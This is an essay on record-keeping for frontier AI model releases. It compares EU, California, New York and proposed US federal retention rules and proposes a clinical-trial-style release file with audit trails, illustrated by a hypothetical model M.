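The version she signed was better for anyone who wants to check a safety claim. It required developers to record their tests and results in enough detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure. Developers had to make these records when reasonably possible, which comes close to requiring them at the time of testing. They also had to keep the information for as long as the model was deployed, plus five years.

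To meet that standard for M, the company would have to keep the 400 dangerous requests, the data it used to remove M's refusals, the scoring rules, the filter settings and a record of which snapshot it tested. An outside tester could then repeat the procedure but might get a different number of failures. If each request independently had a 1.5 percent chance of getting help, a repeat would exceed the limit of 8 failures about 15 percent of the time. A second result of 9 would therefore be weak evidence that the company had misreported the first, but a result of 40 would need an explanation.

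The March amendment brought New York's law much closer to California's by requiring published frameworks and transparency reports. It appears to have removed the replication duty. In their commentaries on the amended act, lawyers stress only the duty to keep unredacted material for five years, which would not cover a test that no published document mentions. The amendment cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones, but it also created an office in New York's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers.

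### The FRONTIER Act

Representative Jay Obernolte's bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would require outside checks of what companies publish. It includes frameworks and transparency reports like California's, and adds two kinds of examination.

Each year, a large developer would have to hire an independent auditor to test whether it had followed its own framework. "Large" here means more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. The auditor would get timely access to the records, staff and systems it reasonably needed, and would report any material deviations and the company's reasons for them. For security, the company could make the auditor read documents on its premises and restrict copying or note-taking. The company would have to keep the audit report, but this part of the bill doesn't require it to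 keep the records the auditor relied on.

The largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would also have to hire an independent verification organization licensed by the Commerce Department. The organization would judge whether the framework and safeguards were good enough, as well as whether the company had followed them. It would report at least every six months to the government and the company at the same time, so managers could not hold back a bad report. Both the company and the organization would have to keep the unredacted report and its supporting materials for at least five years.

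A company that breaks the bill's transparency or verification rules could face a fine of up to $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a new violation. The maximum rises to $10 million for defying an emergency order to suspend or restrict a model. But the list of verification provisions that carry fines omits subsection (l), which covers record-keeping. It does include subsection (k), which only lets state attorneys general sign up for reports and imposes no duty on developers, so this looks like a lettering mistake. If Congress passed the text unchanged, the government could still seek a court order to make a company keep records, but the order couldn't restore deleted ones. A company that destroyed records might also face a fine for failing to give its verifier access to them.

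The definition of deployment leaves a larger gap. Developers must publish a transparency report only when they deploy a model, and the definition excludes giving outsiders a model for the "primary purpose of developing or evaluating" it. Microsoft could have described its GPT-4 test in India that way. A company could therefore run a similar trial with real users and publish nothing about it.

The opinion piece *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (Germer, 2026) called the bill a meaningful step but objected that, "without contemporaneous records and truly independent verification, oversight begins too late". The bill's text supports at least the objection about records. An auditor could inspect whatever a company had written down, but the bill contains no general rule that staff must record a release decision when they make it.

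CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI supports the independent reviews. Obernolte introduced the bill on 23 July 2026. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in late August Representative Suhas Subramanyam was pressing for a committee to take up the bill in September and wanted to add rules on containing AI models. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) still listed it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 9 September. If it does not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

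The bill would also weaken the state laws by stopping states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. These areas make up most of what California and New York require.

### How long the records last

| Law or bill | Record | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Evaluations, safety measures, architecture and integration | 10 years after the model goes on the market |
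| EU code of practice | Key decisions | None stated |
| EU code of practice | Serious incidents | 5 years from the incident or the record of it, whichever is later |
| California | Text removed from published documents | 5 years |
| New York, as signed | Test records detailed enough for replication | As long as the model is deployed, plus 5 years |
| New York, as amended | Unredacted material | 5 years |
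| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Text removed from published documents | 5 years after publication |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Annual audit report | As long as the developer has a frontier model deployed, plus 5 years |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Verification report and supporting materials | 5 years after the assessment |

Five years leaves little margin, since in May 2026 a federal jury was hearing testimony about reviews from 2022 and 2023. Periods that start with an assessment can also end while people still use the product. If a verifier finished assessing M in December 2026, the company could discard the supporting materials in December 2031, even if insurers were still fine-tuning M that month. New York's original formula avoids this by starting the five years only when the company withdraws the model. A board that must choose one retention period for its release files should use this one, and apply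 it to decisions as well as tests. If the EU's ten-year period would end later, the company should keep the technical records until then.

### What a director could confirm about model M

Suppose that M is big enough for all of these regimes, that its company has signed the EU code, and that the FRONTIER Act is in force. On 3 June, the day after customers got access to fine-tuning, a director wants to confirm the approval using only the records that each regime demands. (Her right to see them comes from company law, since none of these rules gives individual directors access.)

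The EU Model Report would help her most. Without the filter, fine-tuned copies of M helped with 31 percent of dangerous requests. The company could hardly deny that opening fine-tuning undermined its earlier case for M's safety, so it would have had to update the report before 2 June. She should find the test results, a description of the filter, and probably the limit of 50 customers, since the code lists staged access as an example of a safety measure. The report must also describe how the company decided, but "the review body approved the release after considering the evaluations" might well satisfy that requirement, and it leaves out the date, the 4–1 vote, the names and the dissent.

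In California she might find nothing. Fine-tuning access does not change M's own weights, so the company could argue that it had not deployed a substantially modified version and owed no new report. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, lists "enabling a new fine-tuning capability" as an example of a substantial modification, if it calls for an assessment of catastrophic risk. In that case the company would have to publish the assessment and its results by launch day, but not the vote. An auditor could later check the customer list against the limit of 50, though perhaps many months after the 51st customer got access.

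New York's original records would have let her commission a repeat of the 400-request test, which no other regime guarantees. She could not have learned from them whether anyone approved the release. No regime would require proof that the reviewers set the limit of 8 failures on 6 May, before they had the results, unless that limit appeared in a dated framework.

The position is worse if the product team never asked for a review, because there would be no updated Model Report or new transparency report, and neither the AI Office nor the director would receive notice that a report was missing.

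## What belongs in the file for each release

No AI law yet makes a company gather all its records on one release in one place, but European drug law does this for clinical trials. Article 57 of the EU's Clinical Trials Regulation requires the sponsor and the investigator (the doctor who runs the trial at a hospital or clinic) to keep a trial master file (TMF). The file must at all times contain the documents that let others verify how they ran the trial and how good the data are. Government inspectors can demand direct access to it.

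A release file applies the same idea to AI. It is an indexed set of records on one release, from the request for review to the record of what the company deployed.

### How a trial master file works

The regulation leaves most of the detail to guidelines. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) published *The content, management and archiving of the clinical trial master file* (2018), written by European inspectors. The international standard is the *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026), the third revision of a text that drug regulators and industry agree on through the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH). The main part of the ICH guideline took effect in the EU in July 2025.

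In E6(R3), "essential records" are the documents and data that together let someone evaluate how a trial was run and whether its results are reliable. It gives 28 criteria for deciding whether a record is essential and a table of more than 50 kinds of record. The table includes the signed protocol (the plan of the trial), the ethics committee's dated approval, patients' consent forms, corrections to the data and reports of rule-breaking. About half of the entries are marked as records that should generally be in place before the trial starts.

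*Assemble Essential Documents in Trial Master File (TMF)* (The Global Health Network, 2014) reproduces an older ICH list that also gave each document's purpose and showed who had to hold it. The purpose of the signed protocol, for example, was to document that the investigator and the sponsor had agreed to it. The purpose column is worth copying because it lets a reader see at once that an unsigned protocol isn't enough.

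The old list also had separate groups of documents for before, during and after the trial. In consultation comments on E6(R3) that the European Medicines Agency published, Catalent Pharma Solutions asked regulators to keep these groups so that sponsors could use the first as a "go/no go checklist". The final table doesn't have them, but a sponsor can use its asterisks in much the same way.

A clinical trial has one master file in two parts. The sponsor keeps one part and each investigator keeps the other. Only the investigator keeps the list that links patients' names to their code numbers, and only the sponsor keeps the master list of who gets which treatment. Investigators must control their own records at all times, and the European Medicines Agency warns that they may lose that control if they upload the records to a system the sponsor runs. Separate control also lets an inspector compare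 the two sets of records, since no single party could have edited both.

The file needs an index, and the sponsor and investigator must keep a record of where each document is, even if the documents are spread over several departments and computer systems. They should keep most documents in one primary system but may leave some elsewhere, such as in a central email archive, if they have defined that archive as part of the file. They must also keep superseded versions of final documents, since an inspector may need to know which protocol applied on the day a patient took a dose.

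People often make important decisions by email, and companies have tended to leave those emails out of the file. In *Storage and filing of essential documents (Trial Master File)* (2010, updated August 2025), the Danish Medicines Agency stresses that emails about important decisions are part of the file. It added this point after finding deviations at several inspections. Under the 2018 guideline, this covers sent and received messages, and sponsors should take care to keep threads and attachments together. Under E6(R3), notes of meetings on important decisions are also essential records. At an AI company, the equivalent would often be a chat thread. A message in which OpenAI's general counsel said whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a review would certainly belong in the file.

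The 2018 guideline predates E6(R3) and refers to the previous version, but the EMA does not appear to have revised it. Neither its inspectors' *3-year work plan for the GCP IWG* (2023), which runs to the end of 2026, nor their *Annual Report of the Good Clinical Practice Inspectors Working Group 2024* (2025) lists a revision. The Danish Medicines Agency's page, updated about three weeks after E6(R3) took effect, still refers sponsors to the 2018 text. So sponsors have to read the two together, using the newer table of essential records where the guideline refers to the old list.

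### Could an outsider work out what happened?

According to the European Medicines Agency, a clinical trial's file should be sufficient to reconstruct what people did, what they decided and why. A reader should also be able to confirm, "without the need for additional explanation" from the staff, that they followed the rules. A release file should likewise let a qualified outsider reconstruct what happened without asking the people involved.

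"Qualified" means that the reader can interpret test logs and deployment records. Many directors can't, so they would need someone to read parts of the file for them. The reader isn't allowed to question the people involved because they may have left, may have forgotten what happened, or may have reason to remember it favorably. If an outsider needs the product manager to explain the file, the check still depends on the product manager's account.

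A file can contain every document on a checklist and still be inadequate. Suppose M's results record 6 failures in 400 requests and the decision names snapshot M-0412, but the results don't identify which snapshot staff tested. The outsider then can't tell whether the review body approved the version that produced the good result. For a similar reason, the EMA warns sponsors not to treat the ICH list as a definitive checklist.

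A company can run this test in an afternoon by giving the file to an engineer from another team and asking her to write a timeline of the release. Whenever she has to ask the product team a question, she has found a gap in the file.

### Ten records for each release

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) lists the evidence an auditor would need at each stage of a model's life and gives an example check for each item. An auditor can use snapshots of the weights to verify that customers got the version that staff evaluated. Board and committee minutes show whether a deployment went ahead despite unresolved safety concerns or dissent. Unredacted reports of attacks on the model show whether engineers fixed the underlying weakness or only blocked the prompts that had worked.

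The paper's table is meant as an illustration and covers the whole company, including training data and privacy assessments. A file on one release can be narrower, but it also needs the request that started the review, which the table does not include.

| Record | What it contains | Owner | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Request for review | What will change, for whom, and the planned launch date | Product lead | Before any outsider gets access, including testers |
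| 2. Scope and snapshot | The exact snapshot, filters, hidden instructions and user group, and the policy clause that applies | Product lead | Before the test plan |
| 3. Test plan | The tests, scoring rules and limits, and how many runs staff will do | Test lead | Before the first result |
| 4. Raw results | Every run, including failed and abandoned ones, with the snapshot and settings | Test lead | When each run ends |
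| 5. Analysis | How staff got from the results to their conclusion, and any data they excluded | Test lead | Before the review body meets |
| 6. Comments and dissent | Reviewers' questions, the answers, and objections in the objectors' own words | Each reviewer | By the day of the decision |
| 7. Decision | The recommendation, the outcome, names, votes, reasons and conditions | Secretary of the review body | Day of the decision |
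| 8. Proof of conditions | Evidence that each condition is in force | The person responsible for the condition | Before the first user gets access, or when the condition falls due |
| 9. Deployment record | What went live, when, and for whom | Deployment engineer | At launch |
| 10. Later changes | Each change to the model, safeguards or access, with its own review or exemption | Deployment engineer | At each change |

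Eight records in this file are marked with an asterisk: the request, scope, test plan, results, analysis, comments, decision and proof that the launch conditions were met. If any of them is missing on launch day, the company should delay the launch.

Reviewers may learn something halfway through testing that calls for a different test. They can amend the test plan, as clinical trial sponsors amend protocols, but they should keep the old version and write down why they changed it. A reader can then judge whether they tightened the test or relaxed it after a bad result.

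Failed and abandoned runs are the records that staff will be most tempted to leave out, and omitting them can make a weak safeguard look adequate. Suppose that fine-tuned copies of M really help with 3 percent of dangerous requests, when the limit is 2 percent. In a test of 400 requests, the expected number of failures is 12. By luck, a single test would still come in at 8 or fewer about 15 percent of the time. If staff run the test five times and file only the best result, the chance of a pass rises to about 56 percent:

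1 − (1 − 0.15)^5 ≈ 0.56

(This assumes the requests and the runs are independent.) The one filed result would be genuine, but a director can discount it properly only if she knows about the other four.

Crashed runs need an entry too, with the results up to that point and the reason for stopping. Otherwise anyone who sees a test going badly can stop it and call it a technical problem.

The release file stays open until the company withdraws the release or replaces it with another that has its own file. The sponsor of a drug trial can archive its file after the trial ends, but a chatbot has no obvious end date because engineers may change its filters and hidden instructions in the weeks after launch.

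AI companies can automate more of their record-keeping than hospitals can. Much of a trial master file starts with someone writing notes about a patient, whereas a testing program can automatically save every prompt, answer and score, and a deployment system can generate most of the deployment record. People still have to write the request, plan, analysis, comments and decision.

The reviewers should control records 3 to 7. The product team should be able to read them, except for dangerous material, but not edit them. This follows the practice in clinical trials, where the investigator has a separate part of the trial master file. The protection is weaker here because the reviewers and the product team work for the same company and may report to the same chief executive, whereas an investigator often works for a hospital.

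When two companies release something together, each may hold only part of the file. Drug sponsors face the same problem when they hire contractors to run parts of a trial. The European Medicines Agency wants the contract to set out who holds which records, how the other party gets access, how they handle correspondence, and what happens if one of them closes down. Such a contract with Microsoft could have given OpenAI's directors a right to see the deployment record of the test in India, though they could have used that right only if they knew about the test.

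### The index for model M

Model M's release file opens on 4 May, when the product team asks for a review. The secretary of the review body creates the index that day from the company's standard list and fills in dates as they are set. On 20 May, after the vote, she adds a line for each condition.

On 24 June, three weeks after launch, a director asks to see it.

| Record | Owner | Due | Filed | Location |
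|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Request to open fine-tuning | Product lead | 4 May | 4 May | Release file |
| 2. Scope: M-0412 with data filter, outside customers, policy version 3 | Product lead | 6 May | 5 May | Release file |
| 3. Test plan: 400 requests, limit of 8 | Test lead | 8 May | 6 May | Release file |
| 4. Raw results: two complete runs, one abandoned | Test lead | 14 May | 13 May | Restricted store |
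| 5. Analysis | Test lead | 18 May | 15 May | Release file |
| 6. Reviewers' comments, one dissent | Reviewers | 20 May | 20 May | Release file |
| 7. Decision: approved 4–1, two conditions | Secretary | 20 May | 20 May | Release file |
| 8a. Proof that the filter screens every training file | Filter engineer | 1 June | **Missing** | |
| 8b. Proof of the 50-customer cap and identity checks | Accounts manager | 1 June | 1 June | Customer database |
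| 8c. Study of the first 60 days | Review body | Before a 51st customer gets access | Not yet due | |
| 9. Deployment record | Deployment engineer | 2 June | 2 June | Deployment log |
| 10. Later changes | Deployment engineer | At each change | None so far | |

The director can see the gap because the secretary created line 8a before the evidence for it existed. If the company had just put M's documents in a folder, she would have had no sign that another was due. A short program could also search the indexes of all releases each morning for empty lines that are past their due date.

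The missing record doesn't prove the filter was off. The engineer may have checked it on 1 June and forgotten to file the result, or may have found a fault and switched it on a week after the first customers arrived. The director should ask for the filter's log from 2 June onwards and the list of training jobs. If the log covers every file that customers trained on, the engineer can add the proof as a late entry, marked with its true date. If it doesn't, nothing supports the manager's statement that the company opened access "with the filter on", and some of the 38 customers may have trained M on unscreened data.

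Line 4 shows why an abandoned run needs an explanation. On 12 May a server failed after 130 requests, and the filtered copy had helped with 2 of them, or 1.5 percent. The complete run the next day had the same rate, so the director has little reason to suspect that someone stopped the test because it was going badly.

Staff who mark a line "not applicable" should have to give a reason and a name, as they would for an exemption. A filed document may also be the wrong one, since someone in a hurry on launch day can upload an empty template. The 2018 guideline requires sponsors to check that the documents are all present, in the right place, correctly indexed and on time. At an AI company, someone other than the owner should open each document and check that it fits the purpose of its line.

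An index can reveal that a record is missing only if someone expected that record. If the review body had agreed on a third condition aloud and nobody had written it down, the index would have no empty line for it. A release that skipped review would have no index.

### One file per release or one per model

The sales team might prefer a single file for model M. Anyone who looked up fine-tuning in that file would find M's original approval and a seemingly complete set of tests, but both would be for a different release.

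Drug sponsors keep a file for each trial, even when several trials involve the same drug. Records that apply to more than one trial, such as the brochure that summarizes what is known about the drug, can be stored once, outside the individual files. An AI company can likewise keep one shared file for M, with the training history, general evaluations and registered snapshots, and refer to the relevant records in each release file.

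Each reference must identify a fixed version, for example "general evaluation of M, version 2, 3 March". If it leads to the latest version instead, a reader in October will see an evaluation that the reviewers did not have in May.

Separate files make it harder to notice risks that build up over several releases. A company might raise a usage limit in April, add web access in May and relax a filter in June, and have a reasonable file for each change but none that covers all three together. So the shared file should list every release of M in date order, and reviewers should read that list before they approve the next release.

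### Where to keep the records

Records in a central store are easier to search, protect and hand to a director. But a snapshot of a large model and the complete logs of a product with millions of users are too big, and often too sensitive, to copy into a document system. The drug rules in the European Medicines Agency's text of E6(R3) allow a repository to hold the essential records or refer to them elsewhere, and under the agency's 2018 guideline sponsors should keep the number of other systems small.

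It makes sense to keep everything that people wrote or decided in the central store and to use pointers for weights and bulky logs. The request, plan, analysis, comments and decision for M would probably take up less space than a few photographs.

A pointer fails when the record it leads to is deleted. Gomez and colleagues give an invented audit finding in which a company had deleted key incident data under its standard retention rule before anyone investigated. The same could easily happen with a release file if an engineer records the location of the deployment log and the logging system deletes the log on schedule 90 days later. Before a pointer goes into the index, its owner should therefore set the source system to keep the record for as long as the release file must exist. A program can test the pointers regularly.

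Sponsors who put a static PDF of a live spreadsheet in the master file must also keep the spreadsheet. For M, a PDF of the results dashboard might show only "6 of 400 (1.5 percent)". The original data would show which six requests got help and whether all six came from the same subject. If they did, that might worry a reviewer much more than the total.

Chat is harder to handle, because filing every message would bury the important ones and discourage people from raising doubts. It is better to require anyone who makes or changes a release decision in chat to file the thread, with its replies and attachments. If the decision is made on a call, someone has to write a short note recording it. The secretary can't know about every conversation, so the rule depends partly on reviewers refusing to act on a decision they can't find in the file.

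### Dangerous and secret material

M's raw results contain 400 dangerous requests and, in the run without the filter, 124 answers that helped with those requests. Few people should be able to read these results. But if the company leaves them out of the index, a director can't tell whether a result is restricted or never existed.

Drug trials have a similar problem with blinding, which means keeping staff or patients from knowing who receives the real drug. A document that reveals this could spoil the trial if the wrong person read it. Sponsors can keep such documents in a separate system and restrict access by role, but the documents are still part of the master file.

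The index should have a line for every restricted record, with a neutral title, the record's date, owner and location, and the roles that can open it. It can also include a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file, so a later reader can check that the file hasn't changed. If even a neutral title would reveal something dangerous, a code number can replace it, as long as someone who can brief the board knows what the number stands for.

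Gomez and colleagues suggest two levels of access for auditors. Generalists would read policies and governance documents on ordinary company systems. Technical evaluators would see weights, attack logs and tests of dangerous capabilities in a "clean room", a computing environment without outside network access. They couldn't copy text, connect a drive or capture the screen there, and they would have to come to a secure room at headquarters for the most sensitive items. The company could also limit the length of access and the number of queries, as OpenAI did when the evaluation group Apollo Research examined the hidden reasoning of its o3 and o4-mini models.

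These measures take time, and managers can easily abuse them by marking an embarrassing result "restricted" to hide it. The security team should therefore decide which material is dangerous, using written criteria, and the product team should have no say. Dissents and decisions rarely need to contain the dangerous details. M's dissenting reviewer could explain her doubts about the filter without including harmful examples, so the whole board could read her dissent.

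### Keeping the file from growing

People who have worked with compliance departments will expect ten records to grow to forty, most of them unread. Drug regulators have tried to prevent this in clinical trials.

Under E6(R3), sponsors should keep trial processes in proportion to the risks to participants and the importance of the data, and avoid "unnecessary complexity, procedures and data collection". They must keep any listed records they produce, but some trials will not produce all of them. Sponsors don't have to document how they decided whether each record was essential. The 2018 guideline is a little stricter on this point, since a sponsor who reduces the documentation must put the justification in the file.

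Under flexible rules, a sponsor who isn't sure what an inspector will want has a reason to keep everything. Catalent's request for a clearer checklist suggests that some companies prefer a fixed list to more discretion. EU inspectors still find serious gaps in essential documents, so keeping more records doesn't guarantee a complete file. An AI company can reduce the uncertainty by deciding in advance which records each kind of release needs.

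EU law has a useful precedent for this. "Low-intervention" trials are, roughly, trials of authorized medicines that add little risk for patients. According to a recital to the 2014 regulation (Official Journal of the European Union, 2014), these trials face less stringent rules on what sponsors must keep in the master file, but go through the same application procedure as other trials.

A company could divide its releases into three tiers on the same principle:

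- **Minor changes**, such as a corrected spelling or a new button color, need a request, the snapshot and settings, a signed exemption and a deployment entry. Most of this can be automatic, and the exemption can cover a whole class of identical changes.
- **Moderate changes**, such as a new feature on an approved snapshot or access for a similar group of users, need all ten lines. The reviewers can refer to earlier tests if they explain in a sentence or two why the results still apply, and the analysis might be one page.
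- **Major changes**, such as a new model, customer fine-tuning, weaker safeguards or the ability to act without supervision, need new tests and the complete file.

The reviewers should assign the tier, because the product team has a deadline and will tend to see its own change as minor. They should explain in one sentence why a release belongs in a lower tier, in line with the 2018 guideline, but they needn't write a separate note for each record they leave out. If unsure, they should choose the higher tier. Limited tests with real users go through the same process, and a test of an unreviewed model counts as a major change no matter how few people take part.

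The reconstruction test can also help a company decide which records to drop. If an outsider could work out what happened equally well without a form, and no law requires the form, the company should drop it. Slide decks that repeat the analysis would probably go first, along with sign-offs from people who had no authority to object.

Teams will learn where the boundaries are and may split a major change into several minor ones. M's product team could propose fine-tuning for one friendly customer as a "technical trial", then for five more, then for everyone else on the same terms. Each request might look harmless next to the previous one, so the reviewers should compare each one with the last fully reviewed version.

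## Making each entry at the time, with a name and a history

The director could see from Model M's index that the proof for the data filter was missing, but a dishonest employee could have hidden the gap. Suppose the filter engineer had noticed the empty line on 23 June, written a short report, typed "1 June" at the top and filed it. The next day the director would have seen a complete index. To catch this, she would need to know who filed the report and when, and whether anyone changed it later.

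### ALCOA and its extensions

Drug inspectors judge records by qualities known as ALCOA: attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original and accurate. ALCOA+ adds complete, consistent, enduring and available, and ALCOA++ adds traceable. ISPE, a society of pharmaceutical engineers, noted that two European drafts released together in 2025 used different versions. EMA's *Guideline on computerised systems and electronic data in clinical trials* (2023) defines all ten qualities.

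| Quality | What it means | Example from M's file |
|---|---|---|
| Attributable | A reader can tell which person or system made the record | The results name the test lead, not "the safety team" |
| Legible | People can read it in its original context | The 400 requests and answers open as text, next to the scoring rules |
| Contemporaneous | Someone, or a system, made it at the time of the event | The testing program saves each answer as M produces it |
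| Original | It is the first capture, or a verified copy | The file holds the program's output, not just a slide with "1.5 percent" on it |
| Accurate | It matches what happened | The total is 6 because six answers really did help |
| Complete | Nothing that a reader needs is missing | The run that crashed after 130 requests is there |
| Consistent | Records use the same terms and do not contradict each other | The plan, results and decision all refer to M-0412 |
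| Enduring | It stays intact for as long as the company must keep it | The deployment log survives the logging system's 90-day deletion |
| Available when needed | Readers can get it promptly | The director can open it while the engineer is on vacation |
| Traceable | Readers can see and understand every change | A corrected score appears next to the old score and the reason |

EMA expects a contemporaneous record's metadata (the information about where the record came from and when) to include both the time of the observation and the time of storage. In an automated test, these are seconds apart. For the engineer's backdated report, the system would show 23 June as the time of storage, whatever date he typed at the top.

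Logging helps least with accuracy. If the test lead scores a harmful answer as a refusal, a perfect log will show who entered the score and when, but the score will still be wrong. Someone has to read the answer to find the error, which is one reason to keep the original answers.

EMA also advises against fields that the computer fills in before anyone enters data. If a review form opens with "Safety concerns: none" already filled in, a director can't tell which reviewers considered the question and which just clicked "submit".

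### What a log entry must hold

The main US rule on audit trails is section 11.10(e) of Title 21 of the federal regulations. It belongs to Part 11, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued in 1997. The current text, in eCFR's *Controls for closed systems*, requires "secure, computer-generated, time-stamped audit trails" of every action that creates, changes or deletes an electronic record. A change may not obscure what was there before, and the company must keep the trail for at least as long as the record.

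FDA's *Electronic Systems, Electronic Records, and Electronic Signatures in Clinical Investigations* (2024) explains how the rule applies to clinical trials. Each entry must contain the date and time, the person who made the change, and the old and new values, and should give the reason if there is one. EMA's list is nearly the same but adds the person's organisation.

Since 2003, FDA has chosen not to enforce some of Part 11, the American rule, including parts of its audit-trail requirement. It recommends that companies decide where they need audit trails based on the risk and what other regulations require. Buta, in *What 21 CFR Part 11 §11.10(e) Actually Requires of an Audit Trail*, calls §11.10(e) one of the most under-implemented requirements in the industry, because many teams log who changed what, add a timestamp, and assume that is enough.

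Annex 11, the part of the European drug manufacturing guidelines that covers computer systems, dates from 2011 and is being revised. According to ProPharma's *Annex 11 2011 Version vs. Annex 11 2025 Draft Version*, companies need only consider audit trails on the basis of risk under the 2011 text, whereas the draft makes them mandatory for systems that control processes or manage data. The draft, reposted in Part11Solutions' *EU Draft Annex 11*, also requires the system to prompt anyone who changes a value to give a reason.

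Paris (2026), in *European GMP Regulations*, reported from a conference in April that the draft drew about 2,900 comments. EMA's *3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) gives the last quarter of 2026 as the inspectors' target for sending a final text to the European Commission. On 25 November, Pharmaceutical Online's *How Roche Is Building A Unified Data Governance Launchpad* still described the revision as a work in progress. An AI company can copy the draft's better ideas without waiting for the final text, since it would be adopting them voluntarily.

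For a release file, each log entry should hold:

- the person or system that acted, and in what role
- the record, and the field within it
- the old value and the new one
- the date, time and time zone
- the reason for any change to an existing record

The time has to come from a clock that the user can't adjust. FDA recommends that only system administrators be able to change a system's date or time, and that companies document each change. Time zones matter too. If a reviewer in London approves a release at 01:00 on 21 May and an engineer in San Francisco launches it at 17:30 on 20 May, the launch seems to come first, but it happened half an hour after the approval.

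The log should record deliberate actions, such as saving or submitting, and any edit to a field that someone has already completed. FDA does not expect companies to log every keystroke. M's dissenting reviewer could therefore rewrite her objection ten times before submitting it, and the log would show only what she submitted and any later changes.

If the form flags an entry, however, FDA wants the log to show the original answer, the prompt and the correction. Suppose a results form rejects "9 of 400" because it exceeds the limit, and the tester then enters "8". A log that held only the 8 would hide the fact that the tester changed the result after the form rejected it.

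### Who may not switch logging off

The people whose work the log covers should not be able to edit it or turn it off. EMA's 2023 guideline rules this out for ordinary users. If administrators can turn the log off, the system should automatically record when they do. The draft Annex 11 is stricter and lets only an administrator with no part in the manufacturing work turn it off.

At an AI company this excludes the product team, the testers, the members of the review body and the executives who approve releases. It may also exclude many engineers, because people who maintain a testing system often have full control over it. The company could give control of the logs to its security team and a second copy to internal audit. The copy matters because an administrator who can switch off a log may also be able to delete the entry showing that it was switched off.

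EMA applies the same reasoning to drug companies. A sponsor should never have exclusive control of the data that doctors enter, and should be able to check its version against a copy that it does not hold. (Cryptographic methods can make tampering with a log evident too, and the next section deals with them.)

Sometimes a log contains something it shouldn't, such as a patient's name. The data-governance section of ICH E6(R3) permits changes to an audit trail in rare cases like this, if the company logs the change and the justification. An AI company will occasionally need this exception, for example when a tester pastes a working recipe for a toxin into the "reason" field. The security team can remove the recipe, but should leave a marker with the date, their names and the reason for the removal.

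### Why someone has to read the log

Logs deter people only if somebody reads them. EMA expects sponsors to have procedures for reviewing audit trails and to concentrate on critical data. Reviewers can look for missing data, signs of manipulation, unauthorized access, and entries made at unusual times or dates. FDA says only that periodic review "may be helpful". Under E6(R3), the review should be planned, and its extent should depend on the risks of the trial.

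The draft Annex 11 usefully adds that the reviewer should be someone not directly involved in the work, and that the review should normally take place before the factory releases the batch. For an AI company, this would mean reading the log before the review body votes and checking the last few entries again before launch.

Nobody could usefully read every line, since one run of M's test produces at least 400 entries. The reviewer should look for a handful of patterns:

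- a limit or scoring rule that someone changed after the first result came in
- runs that stopped early, and who stopped them
- scores that changed from "helped" to "refused"
- approvals from people who never opened the results
- a burst of new records just before a deadline

Each of these patterns can have an innocent explanation. The reviewer's job is to compare the reason in the log with other evidence and ask about any mismatch. A program can find the patterns, and both European texts encourage using such tools.

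### How to add a record late without deceiving anyone

People forget to file records, and if a company punishes every late one, staff will backdate them instead. EMA recommends a working environment that "actively encourages reporting of omissions and erroneous results". Staff need a legitimate way to add a missing record later, and the record must show that it was added late.

A late entry should give the date of the event and the date of the entry as separate fields, along with the author's name and the reason for the delay. It should not replace anything. If the index listed an item as "missing" for three weeks, a reader should still be able to see that. E6(R3) also requires that records from around the time of the original entry support any correction to trial data. For late entries at an AI company, this would usually mean attaching system logs or messages from the day of the event.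 An author writing from memory should say so in the entry.

Facts are easier to add to a record late than reasons are. An engineer who writes in June that the filter was on in May can cite a log that anyone can check. A reviewer who writes in June why she voted for a release in May has nothing comparable to cite, and by then she knows how the release turned out. If it went badly, she will tend to remember more doubts than she had, or better reasons for dismissing them. Directors should give little weight to late explanations of a decision unless messages from the time support them.

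Financial auditors follow a similar rule in AS 1215, the documentation standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of companies listed in the United States. Auditors must finish all necessary procedures and obtain sufficient evidence before they release their report. They then have a deadline for assembling the final file, and the Board decided in 2024 to cut it from 45 days to 14. After the deadline, they may not delete or discard anything in the file. They may add documents, but each addition must show the date, the name of the person who prepared it and the reason for adding it.

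Auditors may use the grace period to put their papers in order, but not to do work they should have done before signing. An AI company could adopt the same rule. M's test lead might have a few days after the vote to attach a missing chart, but a test she runs after the vote cannot count as support for it.

AS 1215 does not fit release files perfectly because a release file, unlike an audit file, stays open until the company withdraws the product. European law similarly requires any alteration to a trial master file after archiving to be traceable, but that rule also takes effect only at the end. A company whose release may run for years should therefore lock records one at a time. The request, plan, results, analysis, comments and decision could all lock on the day of the vote, so that anything new in them after that is automatically a late entry.

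### Five entries from model M's log

The names are invented, and all times are in coordinated universal time (UTC).

| Time of entry | Who | What happened | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 May, 15:20 | L. Brandt, test lead | Created test plan, version 1. Limit: 8 of 400 | New record |
| 12 May, 11:47 | Testing program, in a run that L. Brandt started | Run status changed from "running" to "stopped" after 130 requests. The copy had helped with 2 | Server failure (error report attached) |
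| 18 May, 09:05 | L. Brandt, test lead | In the analysis, changed the snapshot from "M-0421" to "M-0412" | Typing error. The run log has M-0412 |
| 20 May, 16:32 | S. Iyer, secretary of the review body | Created decision: approved 4–1, two conditions | New record |
| 25 June, 10:14 | T. Moreau, filter engineer | **LATE ENTRY.** Changed index line 8a from "missing" to "filed late". Date of event: 1 June. Attached: the filter's log for 1–24 June and the list of training jobs for 2–24 June | "I checked the filter on 1 June and forgot to file the result. I noticed when the director asked on 24 June." |

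The first two entries show that Brandt set the limit six days before the run that crashed. A director who worries that the reviewers chose the 2 percent limit after seeing the 1.5 percent result can check this in a minute, provided the log contains no earlier run.

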